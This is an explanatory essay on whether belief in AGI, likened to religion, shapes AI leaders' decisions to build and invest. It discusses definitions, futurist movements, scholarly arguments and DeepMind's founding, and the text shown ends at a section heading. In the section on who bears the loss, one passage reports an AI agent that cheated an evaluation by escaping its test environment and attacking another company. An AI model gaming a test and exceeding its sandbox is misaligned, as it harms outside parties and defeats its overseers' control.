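# Ideology and belief in AI leaders' decisions to build and invest

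## What AI leaders believe, and four ways belief could relate to their decisions

A small number of founders, chief executives and major investors fund the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) and decide how to build it. Many of these AI leaders expect machines to match or exceed human ability soon, and many think such machines will save humanity or end it. Some think they have a duty to be among the builders. Sociologists, historians and journalists have likened these convictions to a religion and blamed them for risky decisions. Other observers attribute the same decisions to money, rivalry or ambition, or to sound judgment about where the technology was going.

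Most of the companies are frontier labs, which train the most capable AI models. Sam Altman runs OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Dario Amodei left OpenAI and now runs Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind. Elon Musk helped found OpenAI and later started a competitor, xAI. Arthur Mensch, a former DeepMind engineer, runs the French company Mistral. Marc Andreessen, an investor at the venture capital firm a16z, has published a manifesto. Altman has called the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI, according to Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* Yudkowsky now argues that if anyone builds superintelligent AI, everyone will die.

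### AGI, superintelligence and the singularity

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, though definitions vary widely. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, cites an early definition from 1997 work on international security, which described systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and could serve in almost any industrial or military operation. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers proposed five levels of AGI, the lowest of which only requires a system to match unskilled people. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* reports that OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft added a financial condition, that the systems must generate returns of around $100 billion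 or more for early investors.

Two leaders can agree on the facts and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived, because they define it differently. A chatbot might meet DeepMind's lowest level of AGI, while a system that outperformed people at most paid work would fail the Microsoft test until it had made enough money.

Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly everything. The essay *Keep the Future Human* places it above two other stages: AI that does an expert's work with only occasional dumb mistakes, and full AGI, which can do, without help or oversight, everything the most capable people can. Altman has described a lower threshold. He told the newspaper *Die Welt* in 2025 that AI that can make scientific discoveries humans can't make unaided would start to feel like superintelligence, according to *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030*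 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

The singularity is an even looser idea. The futurist Ray Kurzweil popularised the word in 2005 to mean a break in history after which machine intelligence overtakes humanity and nobody can predict what technology will do next. He expected human-level AI around 2029 and a merger of humans and computers around 2045. In July 2026 Altman and Musk said that the singularity had begun. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, points out that Altman means something milder than Kurzweil did, a gradual change that starts while daily life still looks normal. This milder claim is hard to test because almost any new capability counts as confirmation.

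### The movements, and what each implies about speed

Techno-optimism is the belief that technology is the main source of human progress and the best answer to most problems. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) argued that technology is the only perpetual source of economic growth and that more of it can solve any material problem. For AI this means building fast. Andreessen expects AI to prevent deaths from disease, car crashes and friendly fire, so he counts the deaths that a delay would allow as "a form of murder". His list of bad ideas includes "existential risk", the risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. Other movements treat this risk as the most important consideration.

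Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, holds that AI development should go as fast as possible. Its founders base this view on physics. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a 2022 post on the blog of "Beff Jezos" (the physicist Guillaume Verdon), they argue that the universe favours arrangements of matter that capture more free energy. They count life as one such arrangement, intelligence as a faster one, and capitalism as a form of intelligence that works on the scale of a civilisation. They conclude that people should help the process along and leave markets to steer it, since regulators cannot model anything so complicated. One reader commented that a doctor could use the same reasoning to leave a cancer patient untreated. This is a good objection, because the fact that nature tends towards something is not a reason to help it along. The founders also profess no particular allegiance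 to biological humans. Andreessen, who lists two e/acc accounts among his "patron saints", disagrees with them on this and insists that the machines work for people.

Transhumanism is the view that people can and should use technology to overcome biological limits. *The Transhumanist Declaration* (Baily, Sandberg and colleagues, 1998) names ageing, cognitive shortcomings, involuntary suffering and confinement to Earth as limits to overcome. The philosopher Bostrom, one of its many authors, has described human nature as a "work-in-progress" and counts superintelligent machines among transhumanism's themes. Transhumanism does not specify how fast to build such machines. The declaration calls for speeding up beneficial uses of technology and, as an urgent priority, reducing existential risks.

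Singularitarianism is the belief that self-improving machine intelligence will abruptly transform the world, and that people can steer its arrival. Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Singularitarian Principles*, defined a singularitarian as someone who thinks it desirable to create greater-than-human intelligence and "who works to that end". An older definition covered anyone who advocated the idea that a singularity would come, but Yudkowsky wanted a word for people who act. His version of the doctrine favours building such intelligence. He has since reversed his advice and wants AI companies to shut the work down.

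Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, using evidence and calculation. Staff of two charities coined the name in 2012 while founding the Centre for Effective Altruism, according to Giving What We Can's *What is effective altruism?* The movement's introductory page, *Find the best ways to help others*, presents EA as a question about how to use time and money, which doesn't specify what to do about AI. Many effective altruists came to fear extinction from AI, but they split over whether to slow it down or have careful people build it. Ozy Brennan, a writer in these circles, told Religion News Service about parties where half of the guests think the other half are driving humanity extinct.

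Longtermism, which grew out of effective altruism, is the view that the welfare of the very large number of possible future people should weigh heavily in decisions now. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Longtermism* explains that the philosopher William MacAskill distinguishes the view that influencing the long-term future is "a" key moral priority from the strong version, which holds that it is "the" key moral priority. Longtermists usually favour caution with AI, because extinction would prevent every later generation from existing. But a longtermist who expected AI to protect humanity from other dangers could use the same reasoning to argue for building it.

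The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres group many of these movements together under the name TESCREAL, which they coined in 2023. The letters stand for transhumanism, extropianism (a 1990s community interested in mind uploading and life on many planets), singularitarianism, cosmism (the hope that humans will merge with technology), rationalism (a community devoted to better reasoning that formed around Yudkowsky's web forum LessWrong), effective altruism and longtermism. Torres also includes e/acc, since its adherents too want a civilisation that spans galaxies. Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, calls the framework "highly polemical" and thinks it ignores other strands in the history of AI. The grouping is also a poor predictor of decisions, because it includes both people who want to stop AI development and people who want to speed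 it up.

### Four beliefs that travel under one name

The phrase "belief in AGI" causes some of the confusion because it can mean a forecast, a valuation, a promise or threat, or a claim about one's own role. A person can hold any of these without the others.

Some AI leaders predict that AGI is coming soon. Altman told *Die Welt* he would be "very surprised" if by 2030 no model could do things that people cannot. Amodei has predicted that AI will beat humans "in almost everything" by 2027, and Musk guessed in April 2024 that AI would be smarter than any one person by about the end of 2025.

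The valuation is the belief that AGI matters more than anything else. In an essay that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) previewed, Amodei wrote that humanity is entering a "rite of passage" that will test "who we are as a species". Altman said in July 2026 that he was thinking about "what is the next thing" for the first time in more than a decade. In the same interview, he recalled that ten years earlier he and his colleagues had discussed superintelligence over lunch without expecting to live to see it. If he remembers correctly, he can't have helped found OpenAI in 2015 because he expected superintelligence soon, but he might have done so because he believed it was important.

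The reverse combination also exists. Brennan argues that Andreessen expects AI to change the world about as much as the internet did, whereas many people who work on AI safety expect either extinction or a future of immortality and limitless wealth. Much of Andreessen's manifesto supports this reading. He rejects both utopia and apocalypse and writes that change happens only "on the margin". But he also writes of an "intelligence takeoff" to "unimagined heights", so his position is less settled than Brennan suggests.

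Some AI leaders also speak of AI as promising salvation or threatening extinction. Altman called superintelligence "incredible, hugely positive, awesome for the world". Amodei warns of damage on the scale of civilisation, but in *The Adolescence of Technology* he also complains that some of the loudest voices on AI risk in 2023 and 2024 borrowed the language of religion and science fiction. A leader can believe in both the promise and the threat. In a June 2025 blog post, which The Washington Times (2025) covered, Altman welcomed the benefits to hundreds of millions of users but added that a small misalignment, a gap between what an AI does and what people want from it, could do great harm across so many people.

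The role belief is that "we" should be the ones to build AI. OpenAI's founders wrote in its charter that the company "must be on the cutting edge" of AI because advocacy for policy and safety would not be enough. This belief bears most directly on what leaders do. A person who expects AGI soon and is afraid of it could campaign for a ban, as Yudkowsky does, and would start a company to build it only if they also believed that they should be the one to do so. Yudkowsky was already wary of the role belief in 2000, when he excluded from his movement anyone who would count another person's successful AI as a failure. Mensch holds a version of the role belief without believing in AGI. "The whole AGI rhetoric is about creating God," he told *The New York Times*, adding that as an atheist he did not believe in it. *Mistral boss says tech CEOs' obsession with AI outsmarting humans* (Hogg, 2025) recounts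 his argument that Europe needed a champion of its own because it was unsafe to let American competitors set the ground rules.

### Who bears the loss

Risk-taking means accepting a serious chance of loss, and it matters a great deal who bears that loss. A leader may risk personal money or reputation. A company may use up its capital, which hurts its investors and staff. A product may also harm members of the public who had no part in choosing it.

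Andreessen's manifesto includes the line "We believe in risk, in leaps into the unknown." Venture capitalists work largely with other people's money, and the legal notice below the manifesto warns that people who invest in his firm's funds could lose everything. The risk can also fall on the company itself. OpenAI was losing money at the time of The Decoder's report and did not expect an annual profit until 2029. It has also exposed outsiders to risk, in one small case. In July 2026 an agent running on two OpenAI models tried to cheat on an internal evaluation by breaking out of its test environment, getting onto the internet and attacking another company, the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face. OpenAI was able to shut the models down.

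Some of these losses are stronger evidence of conviction than others. An AI leader who profits while strangers bear the risk may need no ideology to do so, just as a factory owner needs none to pollute a river. Staking a personal fortune on AGI is better evidence of belief, though founders in every industry do something similar. Extinction is different because it would kill the leader too. A purely selfish person who took that threat seriously would stop building, unless they thought rivals would continue anyway.

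### How belief and decision could be connected

The simplest connection is causal, meaning that the leader acts on a belief and would have acted differently without it. Altman's tribute to Yudkowsky suggests such a connection, since it credits him with helping to bring about OpenAI. But Altman is describing his own motives, and founders have reasons to prefer explaining their decisions by ideas.

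Selection can link belief to decisions without changing anyone's mind, because people who already believe are the ones who found AI companies, join them or attract investors. Former OpenAI researchers, many with ties to effective altruism, founded Anthropic and raised money from backers in the same movement. Selection would fill the top jobs with believers even if belief had no effect on what they did there. The investors need not share the belief, and may invest only because they have noticed that people with large ambitions sometimes build large companies.

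Rationalisation means adopting or stressing a belief because it justifies what one already wants to do. It need not involve lying. The Washington Times noted that Altman has a large financial incentive to talk up AI, and a writer at Quartz read Amodei's warnings as partly a "positioning statement" for his company. Andreessen argues that innovation is "inherently philanthropic" because inventors capture only about 2% of the value they create. Alongside that argument, Mother Jones notes that his firm has invested in dozens of AI companies. Such incentives are only a reason for suspicion, since people can profit from things they sincerely believe.

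Finally, belief and decision may both respond to evidence about the technology. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei pointed out that four years earlier AI models could hardly write one sensible line of code, and that they now wrote most of the code at the leading AI firms. Anyone who watched that happen had reason to expect more progress and to invest, without any ideology. This explanation suits the forecast best, because progress in coding is evidence about what AI will soon do but cannot show that any particular company should build it.

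All four relationships can occur in one career, though they predict different things. A student might join a lab out of conviction, rise because investors like conviction, and hold on to it later because the value of her shares depends on it.

| Connection | When belief and profit conflict | What non-believers in the same position do | When progress stalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causation | The leader gives up profit | Build less, or build differently | The leader carries on for as long as the conviction lasts |
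| Selection | The pressures of the job decide | Much the same as believers, but few of them get the position | Current leaders respond to the market; fewer believers rise to replace them |
| Rationalisation | The leader takes the profit and reinterprets the belief | The same, with a different justification | The leader follows the money, and the belief survives while it is useful |
| Shared evidence | No fixed prediction | The same, if they have seen the same results | Conviction and spending fall together |

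Most decisions don't show which of these accounts is right, because a believer and a profit-seeker would make the same choice. In 2019, for example, Brockman and Sutskever, two of OpenAI's founders, announced a new legal structure in *The OpenAI Mission*. They explained that it would serve the mission and, in particular, help raise more capital.

Conflicts are more informative, and a promise in OpenAI's charter would create one. OpenAI commits to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before it does. The typical trigger is a better-than-even chance of success within two years. By the leaders' own forecasts that point has been reached, yet OpenAI still competes with Anthropic. This is what we would expect if their beliefs were rationalisations. But OpenAI's leaders judge for themselves whether a rival shares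 their values and whether it is ahead, and they could sincerely believe that neither is true. The unused promise is therefore only modest evidence against the view that belief causes their decisions.

Mensch does not believe in AGI, yet his company, Mistral, raised $113 million a month after its launch, when it had no product and had barely begun to hire. It went on to build large models and sign a partnership with Microsoft. Belief in AGI is evidently not necessary to raise money and build large models. Belief may still matter, since American labs run by believers have spent far more, and Mensch himself made a bold forecast that AI would force workers to retrain within about two years. Hogg observes that Mensch also wanted light regulation in Europe, and this interest might partly explain his readiness to dismiss the dangers.

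## Is belief in AGI a religion?

Hogg reports that Mensch also called his rivals' talk of machines outsmarting people a "very religious" fascination. Associated Press' *AI Apocalypse?* (2025) quotes Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, as saying that people who talk about building one true AI sound "almost as if they think they're creating God or something". Both men compete with the companies they are describing, so the comparison is partly an insult. Kurzweil, however, eventually said yes when the Associated Press asked him whether AI was his religion.

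Scholars were comparing belief in AGI to religion long before ChatGPT existed. Much of the disagreement about AGI comes from their using the word "religion" in different senses.

### What counts as a religion

Religion can be defined substantively, by what its members believe in, usually gods or other supernatural beings, or functionally, by what it does for them, such as giving them ultimate meaning, a community and shared rituals. The historian of religions David Chidester, for example, defines religion as working out what it means to be human in relation to the superhuman and the subhuman. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) uses this definition to classify transhumanism as a religious movement, although transhumanist groups generally call themselves philosophical or scientific. Geraci also borrows Chidester's term "authentic fake", for practices that are fraudulent but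 still serve a real religious function.

By a substantive definition, most AI leaders' belief in AGI is not a religion. OpenAI's charter, for example, defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, which involves nothing supernatural. Mensch's atheism is a reason to reject AGI only if AGI means something like a god. By a functional definition, belief in AGI can easily be a religion, since a person can find purpose, colleagues and a sense of destiny in building it. The problem with this definition is that people also find these things in football clubs and political parties.

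Scholars have not settled on either kind of definition. Catherine Albanese, quoted in Engelsberg Ideas' *Inside the Collective Unconscious*, says religion is hard to define "because it thrives both within and outside of boundaries". In a 2026 essay for The Immanent Frame, a site of the Social Science Research Council, the sociologist Stef Aupers admits that treating AI as a spirit or deity falls outside the usual definitions, because it has no long tradition, institutions or established doctrine, and because people may find it hard to believe that a machine they made is really a god. He blames the definitions, borrowing the sociologist Ulrich Beck's phrase "zombie categories" for concepts that scholars keep using after the world they described has gone. He has a point about tradition, since no new religion can have a long one. But if every missing feature is taken as proof that the definition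 is out of date, no evidence could count against calling something a religion.

### Noble's history and Geraci's parallels

The historian David Noble argued that Christianity helped to produce modern engineering. In his 1997 book *The Religion of Technology*, he traced the enthusiasm for technology to two old convictions: that the apocalypse is near, and that knowledge can recover what humanity lost in Eden. A 2011 blog post, also called *The Religion of Technology*, quotes him as saying that he meant this "literally and historically", because technology and religion had evolved together.

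According to Stalder's review of *The Religion of Technology*, Noble's story begins in the ninth century, when the philosopher John Scotus Erigena proposed that practising the mechanical arts could restore some of the godlike knowledge that Adam lost in the Fall. This gave Christians, who had looked for salvation by withdrawing from the world, a reason to seek it by mastering nature. Noble follows the idea through medieval brotherhoods, Francis Bacon, Isaac Newton and American Protestant engineers to modern work on nuclear weapons, space travel, AI and genetic engineering. He argues that AI researchers try to free the mind, once considered the divine part of a person, from the body. The roboticist Hans Moravec hoped to copy minds into computers and reasoned that with enough scattered copies "our permanent death would be unlikely". Noble thought that such projects had failed to meet basic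 human needs because they were "inspired more by prophets than by profits".

Noble shows convincingly that many engineers were pious, but piety is weak evidence of motive. Almost everyone in medieval and early modern Europe was Christian, so engineers there would have used Christian language whatever their motives. For recent decades, he relies partly on what he calls "unspoken otherworldly aspirations", which are hard to test. In Trust's *Visionaries fulfilling the divine plan* finds much fascinating history in the book but thinks Noble sometimes strains to fit it into his pattern. Stalder complains that Noble treats all Christian denominations alike. He also judges the chapter on the atomic bomb the weakest of those on modern projects, perhaps because wartime planning left little room for any motive other than winning. Applying Noble's argument to AI today raises the same problem, since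 money and rivalry may leave just as little room for religious motives.

In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008), a scholar of religion and technology, found three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalypses in popular science books by Moravec and Kurzweil. These are alienation from the present world, longing for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of human beings so that they can live there in purified bodies. For Moravec and Kurzweil, the source of alienation is the body, which learns slowly, forgets and dies. The new world is cyberspace, which people will enter by uploading their minds. Both also expect to resurrect the dead by simulating them. In their account, evolution and the exponential growth of computing take the place of God, because they make the happy ending inevitable.

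The match is close, and Moravec and Kurzweil, who were raised in a culture full of Christian stories, are unlikely to have arrived at the idea of resurrection by chance. But they wrote books about the future and do not run frontier labs, and the parallel is looser for today's AI leaders. Amodei's hopes for AI, as the Associated Press summarises them, include defeating most diseases, lifting billions of people out of poverty and reviving democracy. Secular reformers have wanted all of these for centuries, and none of them requires people to have new bodies.

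Geraci's definition of "apocalyptic" also excludes some of the people whom journalists call apocalyptic. In an excerpt published by ThePrint, he separates apocalyptic stories, in which a better world follows the end of this one, from merely eschatological stories, in which the world just ends. Yudkowsky's warning that superintelligence will kill everyone is of the second kind. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, nevertheless combines the hopes and the fears in one six-step pattern: a corrupted world, a prophecy, a time of trials, a threat to humanity's survival, a divine rescue and a utopia. Thelot casts the researcher who works out how to align AI with human values as the divine rescuer.

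The rescuer is the part of the pattern closest to AI leaders' decisions, because it resembles the belief that "we" should be the ones to build AI. The physicist Max Tegmark told the Associated Press that the heads of the four big American AI companies are like prophets with four versions of the Gospel, all saying that AI is so dangerous "that I have to do it and nobody else". But a person can reach that conclusion without any religious influence, as a surgeon might who insists on operating because the other surgeons in town seem careless.

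Geraci uses Japan to argue that a society's religion affects how it receives robots. In Shinto, sacred power can reside in rocks, trees and manufactured objects, and when Japanese factories first installed industrial robots, priests often performed rituals for them. Popular books on robotics in Japan present robots as a welcome part of ordinary life, with little about leaving the body behind. This suggests that the technology allows visions other than the Western one. However, Japan and the United States differ in many ways besides religion, and the comparison covers how the public sees robots, not why people pay to build them.

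### Weber and the spirits in the software

The sociologist Max Weber argued that science leads to a "disenchantment of the world", in which people stop believing in mysterious forces and come to think that they can, in principle, "master all things by calculation". If he was right, programmers should be among the people least likely to start a religion.

In 2001, Aupers spent four months in Silicon Valley and interviewed about 40 people who worked on computing, virtual reality and AI. Some of them expected technology to save them. "I will become a god!" said a programmer who went by the name Reason. Others described something closer to magic. Programmers at Apple, Microsoft and Atari told him that complex software felt alive and did things that nobody could predict. One designer expected AIs to become too complex to understand, so that people would talk and bargain with them as their ancestors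 had with spirits. Aupers explains this with the anthropologist Bronislaw Malinowski's theory that magic grows out of a feeling of powerlessness before nature, though here people feel powerless before machines they built themselves.

A builder who expects salvation has a reason to hurry, while one who expects an uncontrollable spirit has a reason to hesitate. So even if Silicon Valley is religious in Aupers's sense, we still don't know whether its religion encourages risk. His interviews also predate all of today's frontier labs, and he concedes that the evidence for techno-religion is "overly anecdotal".

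His findings are compatible with a modified version of Weber's thesis. The essay *Are We Really Disenchanted?* endorses another writer's view that people really did become disenchanted "and sometimes we hate it", and proposes that much of the old enchantment has moved to technology. Geraci similarly told the Associated Press that AI may appeal to people in Silicon Valley because they have already given up the ordinary ways of finding transcendence. This is plausible, but he also thinks that human beings are "inherently religious", and anyone who assumes this will see religion in every strong commitment.

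Beth Singler, an anthropologist at the University of Zurich, is more cautious about what speakers really believe. In Farsight's interview *Deus in Machina*, she suggests that futurists absorb old religious ideas, mostly from Western Protestantism, by "epistemic osmosis", often without noticing. If people think of God simply as all-knowing and all-powerful, an AI that keeps getting smarter and sees more and more data starts to look like a god. Singler places religious talk about AI on a spectrum from the metaphorical to the metaphysical and says that nobody can prove where a given speaker stands. For example, when the investor Peter Thiel talks about AI and the Antichrist, it is unclear how literally he means it.

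Singler and Watts (2024), in *The Eschatological Future of Artificial Intelligence*, call AI a millenarian project, one that awaits a total transformation of the world, because its ultimate goal "always seems to be in the future". This argument is weaker now that Altman and Musk say the singularity has begun. Believers sometimes announce that a prophecy has come true in a less visible way, and Altman's claim of a milder singularity slightly resembles this. But anyone who uses AI to code can see its progress.

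### The creed of an empire, or a conspiracy theory

Journalists have focused more on what the belief does for the companies. Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025), which draws on interviews with more than 260 people employed by or close to OpenAI, according to Big Think, compares the company to a colonial empire. As TechCrunch's *Karen Hao on the Empire of AI* presents her argument, every empire needs an ideology to justify its expansion. European powers promised to save souls while they extracted resources, and AI companies promise that AGI will benefit all humanity. The Intercept (2026), which is itself a party to a lawsuit against OpenAI, lists some of the harms that Hao describes, which fall on the public rather than on AI leaders and include extreme water use and the exploitation of the workers who prepare data.

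Hao says that some of the people she interviewed had voices "shaking from the fervor of their beliefs in AGI". This is good evidence that at least some believers are sincere, but neither it nor the colonial comparison shows that their sincerity drives the expansion. Many missionaries sincerely wanted to save souls, while many of the merchants who sailed with them wanted silver and found the missionaries useful. An ideology can motivate some members of an organisation while others use it to rationalise what they do for other reasons.

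Will Douglas Heaven, a journalist at *MIT Technology Review*, compares AGI to a conspiracy theory in *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time* (2025), pointing to magical thinking, the pursuit of hidden truths and a desire for transcendence. He argues that the belief draws money and talent away from tangible problems, distorts the discussion of real risks and serves the interests of powerful companies. The comparison is useful for highlighting the belief's resistance to disproof. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, is suspicious of the excitement partly because definitions of AGI are "all over the map", and a forecast is difficult to refute when the definition of what it predicts can change. But conspiracy theories usually involve a secret plot, whereas AI companies announce their plans publicly and release products that people can test.

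If belief in AGI benefits the companies, fear of it might too. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that the people who warn most loudly about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry. This claim is about the warnings' effects and doesn't imply that they are insincere, since a person who honestly tries to frighten investors away from a technology can end up attracting them to it.

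### Two AI cases and a moon landing

How much depends on the definition is easier to see with particular cases.

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, led chants of "Feel the AGI!" around the office, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Myth of AGI*. In 2023 he told his team that they would "definitely" build a bunker before releasing AGI, and that entering it would be optional. A researcher quoted in an excerpt from Hao's book on Slashdot said Sutskever was among those who believe AGI will bring about "a rapture", and meant it literally. The word is the researcher's, not Sutskever's. Fortune (2025) reports that the bunker was meant to protect the scientists, because governments everywhere would want such a powerful technology. This is a geopolitical worry, similar to ones nuclear physicists had.

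Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who made a fortune from self-driving cars, founded a church called Way of the Future. Epstein recounts in *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion* that Levandowski registered it with the American tax authorities and told them it would promote the worship of "a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence". Levandowski said in 2017 that this god would not make lightning, but that there was no better word for something a billion times smarter than the smartest human. Singler compares this to a Turing test for divinity, in which a machine that does everything a god does counts as a god. Levandowski closed the church in 2021 and gave its remaining funds, about $172,000, to the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation. In 2023 he announced that he was restarting it with a "couple thousand people".

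The Apollo programme is a good comparison because it was a government engineering project with a secular goal, yet it was full of religion. The crew of Apollo 8 read from Genesis, and Pope Paul VI called their voyage a "millennial event". Buzz Aldrin took communion on the moon with a kit from his pastor. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Of God and the Machine*, President Nixon called the week of the landing the greatest since the Creation, and the evangelist Billy Graham corrected him, saying that Christ's birth, crucifixion and resurrection were greater.

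| Feature | "Feel the AGI" at OpenAI | Way of the Future | Apollo programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| A god or supernatural being | No, a very capable machine | Partly, a god that engineers have yet to build | For many astronauts, but not as the programme's goal |
| A promise of salvation | Partly, if the "rapture" report is right | Yes, help and guidance from the new god | Only in speeches |
| Shared ritual | Yes, chanting | Some worship, with few details | Yes, scripture and communion |
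| A community with a mission | Yes | Yes, but small | Yes, and very large |
| A religious institution | No | Yes, a registered church | No |
| A long tradition | No | No | Borrowed from Christianity |

By a substantive definition of religion, Way of the Future is the most religious of the three as an organisation, and the chants at OpenAI hardly qualify. If ritual and community matter more, OpenAI scores higher than Way of the Future, and Apollo scores at least as high as OpenAI. These scores are rough, because sales teams chant too and a slogan is much weaker evidence of ritual than communion is.

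The ranking also has little to do with influence over AI. The church had $172,000 left to give away, far too little to finance a frontier lab, while OpenAI, which scores lower on the criteria of gods and institutions, has spent billions.

Noble would accept Apollo's high score. He devoted a chapter to space exploration, titled "The Ascent of the Saints", and would call both Apollo and the pursuit of AGI religious. But the United States went to the moon largely to beat the Soviet Union, and Noble shows that the military financed much of the research behind space travel and AI. Religious language was common throughout Apollo, yet it explains little about why Congress paid for the program. So we can't establish why anyone invests in AGI from similar language at OpenAI.

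### Objections and replies

Critics of the comparison can say that it fits any ambitious cause. Revolutionaries, environmentalists and start-up founders all see the present as corrupt, believe in a better future and have a band of committed people. Geraci can reply that his parallels are more specific, because most causes do not promise immortality or the resurrection of the dead. This reply is good for Kurzweil but much weaker for an AI leader who expects only that software will soon do most office work.

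A resemblance to religion also doesn't show whether a prediction is true. Thelot concludes from the similarities that warnings about AI matter less for policy and are more interesting as expressions of "repressed ancient anxieties", but this does not follow. A forecast that a dam will burst also includes a prophecy, a time of trials and a few people who could prevent disaster. We would still check it by inspecting the dam. Geraci avoids this mistake by saying that the religious content of these ideas deserves public debate whether or not the predictions are accurate.

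A more modest version of Thelot's argument is that people may accept a familiar story on too little evidence. The essay *The credibility of apocalyptic claims* compares the warnings of evangelical Christians, climate scientists and AI researchers, and argues that implicit religious narratives lead the philosopher Toby Ord to overstate the danger of AI relative to climate change. If so, the right response is to examine the evidence for each claim separately, as Tegmark does. He thinks the scientific case for transhumanist theories like Kurzweil's is no stronger than the case for an afterlife, yet he takes the dangers of unregulated AI seriously enough to have helped organise an open letter calling for a pause.

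Another objection is that the religious language may be a joke or a sales technique. Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, answers with the example of Lincoln Cannon, a Mormon transhumanist who says that the Christian resurrection and the singularity are "the same thing" in his mind. Cannon is evidently sincere, but he sells health supplements and does not run an AI lab. A better example is Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment posted on LessWrong, a forum whose members were almost all atheists. It describes a future superintelligence that tortures everyone who failed to help create it, a punishment much like hell. The idea apparently frightened some readers, and Yudkowsky banned the topic and said that it had caused them "actual psychological damage."

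Even so, some readers' fear doesn't show what a chief executive believes. According to Singler, some of the new groups forming around AI openly say they want to use religion as a "technology" for drawing people in. CNTR's *AI and the Mechanics of Belief*, a Brown University research project, asks how to distinguish actual risks from apocalyptic metaphors that help attract resources, and so far nobody has a reliable method.

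The most important objection here is that a belief can be religious without changing any decision. Geraci conceded in 2010 that Western robotics research "does not and cannot depend upon" promises of immortality. When he visited Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, where Moravec had worked, many people told him they had never discussed those promises before. About 30% of the robotics enthusiasts who answered his survey had read at least one of the apocalyptic books, but reading Kurzweil does not mean that someone built a robot because of him.

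Geraci thinks the beliefs had more effect on funding. Kurzweil spoke to Congress in favour of the nanotechnology bill that became law in 2003, and Geraci writes that advocacy by Kurzweil and others led Congress to double its spending on the field. Geraci gives no evidence that Congress would have spent less without Kurzweil, and many of nanotechnology's supporters did not expect to live forever. Singularity University is a stronger case. Kurzweil and his allies founded it in California on his ideas, used his books as textbooks and obtained money from Google, so it is hard to see how it would have existed without the belief. But it taught courses to executives and graduates, which is a much smaller risk than building a frontier model.

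Geraci also told the Associated Press that twenty years ago the fantasy of superintelligence "wasn't really generating a lot of money". People who devoted their careers or fortunes to it then had little to gain financially from professing the belief. If conviction ever drove AI leaders' decisions, its effect should be easiest to find in those years, before belief in AGI and the pursuit of profit favored the same decisions.

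## Tracing the ideas from futurist movements to AI companies

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, in London in 2010, when few investors thought AGI would make money. In a Stanford conversation published by McDowell (2026), Hassabis recalled that the founders took no salary and that their couple of million dollars of funding "wouldn't even cover an intern these days". Founders of ordinary start-ups also go without pay in the hope of getting rich, but AGI offered so little prospect of that in 2010 that DeepMind's founders must have got their goal from somewhere else.

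### Gebru and Torres's argument

Torres and Gebru argue that AI companies inherited the goal from the movements they call TESCREAL. Torres was raised as an evangelical Christian, lost that faith, and took up transhumanism, one of these movements, writing about AI in the early 2010s alongside some of its best-known figures. Torres now self-describes as an "ardent apostate". According to Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the pair coined the acronym while Torres was curating a series of articles on eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling heredity.

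Gebru and Torres made the full argument in a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*. They start by linking the movements to eugenics. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was a prominent eugenicist. They distinguish a first wave of eugenics, which tried to change populations over generations by influencing who had children, from a second wave, which aims to redesign people directly with genetic engineering and other technologies. They place transhumanism in the second wave and treat it as the root of the other six movements.

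The later movements built on these ideas. Longtermism added the argument that if trillions of people could live in the far future, many as digital minds, then a technology that could create or prevent that future matters more than almost anything happening today.

Another part of the argument is that the same people appear across the movements. Yudkowsky was active on the extropians' mailing list, wrote the principles of singularitarianism and founded the rationalists' main forum. Bostrom helped write the transhumanists' declaration and later made much of the case for longtermism. The computer scientist Ben Goertzel, who promoted cosmism, once employed Legg. The AI companies also took the name of their goal, "artificial general intelligence", from this circle. TIME reports that Legg came up with the phrase in 2002, unaware that the physicist Mark Gubrud had used it in 1997, and that Legg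 and Goertzel made it popular.

Gebru and Torres infer motive from the movements' ancestry and overlap. They argue that the values behind much of the pursuit of AGI are "rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition" and that racism, ableism and other attitudes of the old eugenicists remain widespread among the people building it. They say the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, while talk of "safety" helps companies avoid accountability. They urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks, for which developers can create safety protocols. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary of the paper, highlights this objection to systems whose uses are "undefined". The objection is a sensible engineering argument that does not depend on any link between transhumanism and eugenics.

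In 2026 Torres extended the thesis to particular companies, linking the bundle to every frontier lab in a forthcoming encyclopedia entry, according to Religion News Service. Altman has put tens of millions of dollars into longevity research, expects people and machines to merge, and has written that "we will be the first species ever to design our own descendants". Torres describes Anthropic as "essentially an EA company". Altman's remark about descendants is the strongest evidence here because it is a transhumanist idea in his own words. His longevity funding is weaker evidence because rich people have always spent money on trying to live longer.

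### How DeepMind found its first investor

DeepMind is a good test of the thesis because its founders left a record from before they were famous, and two of them became interested in AGI in quite different ways.

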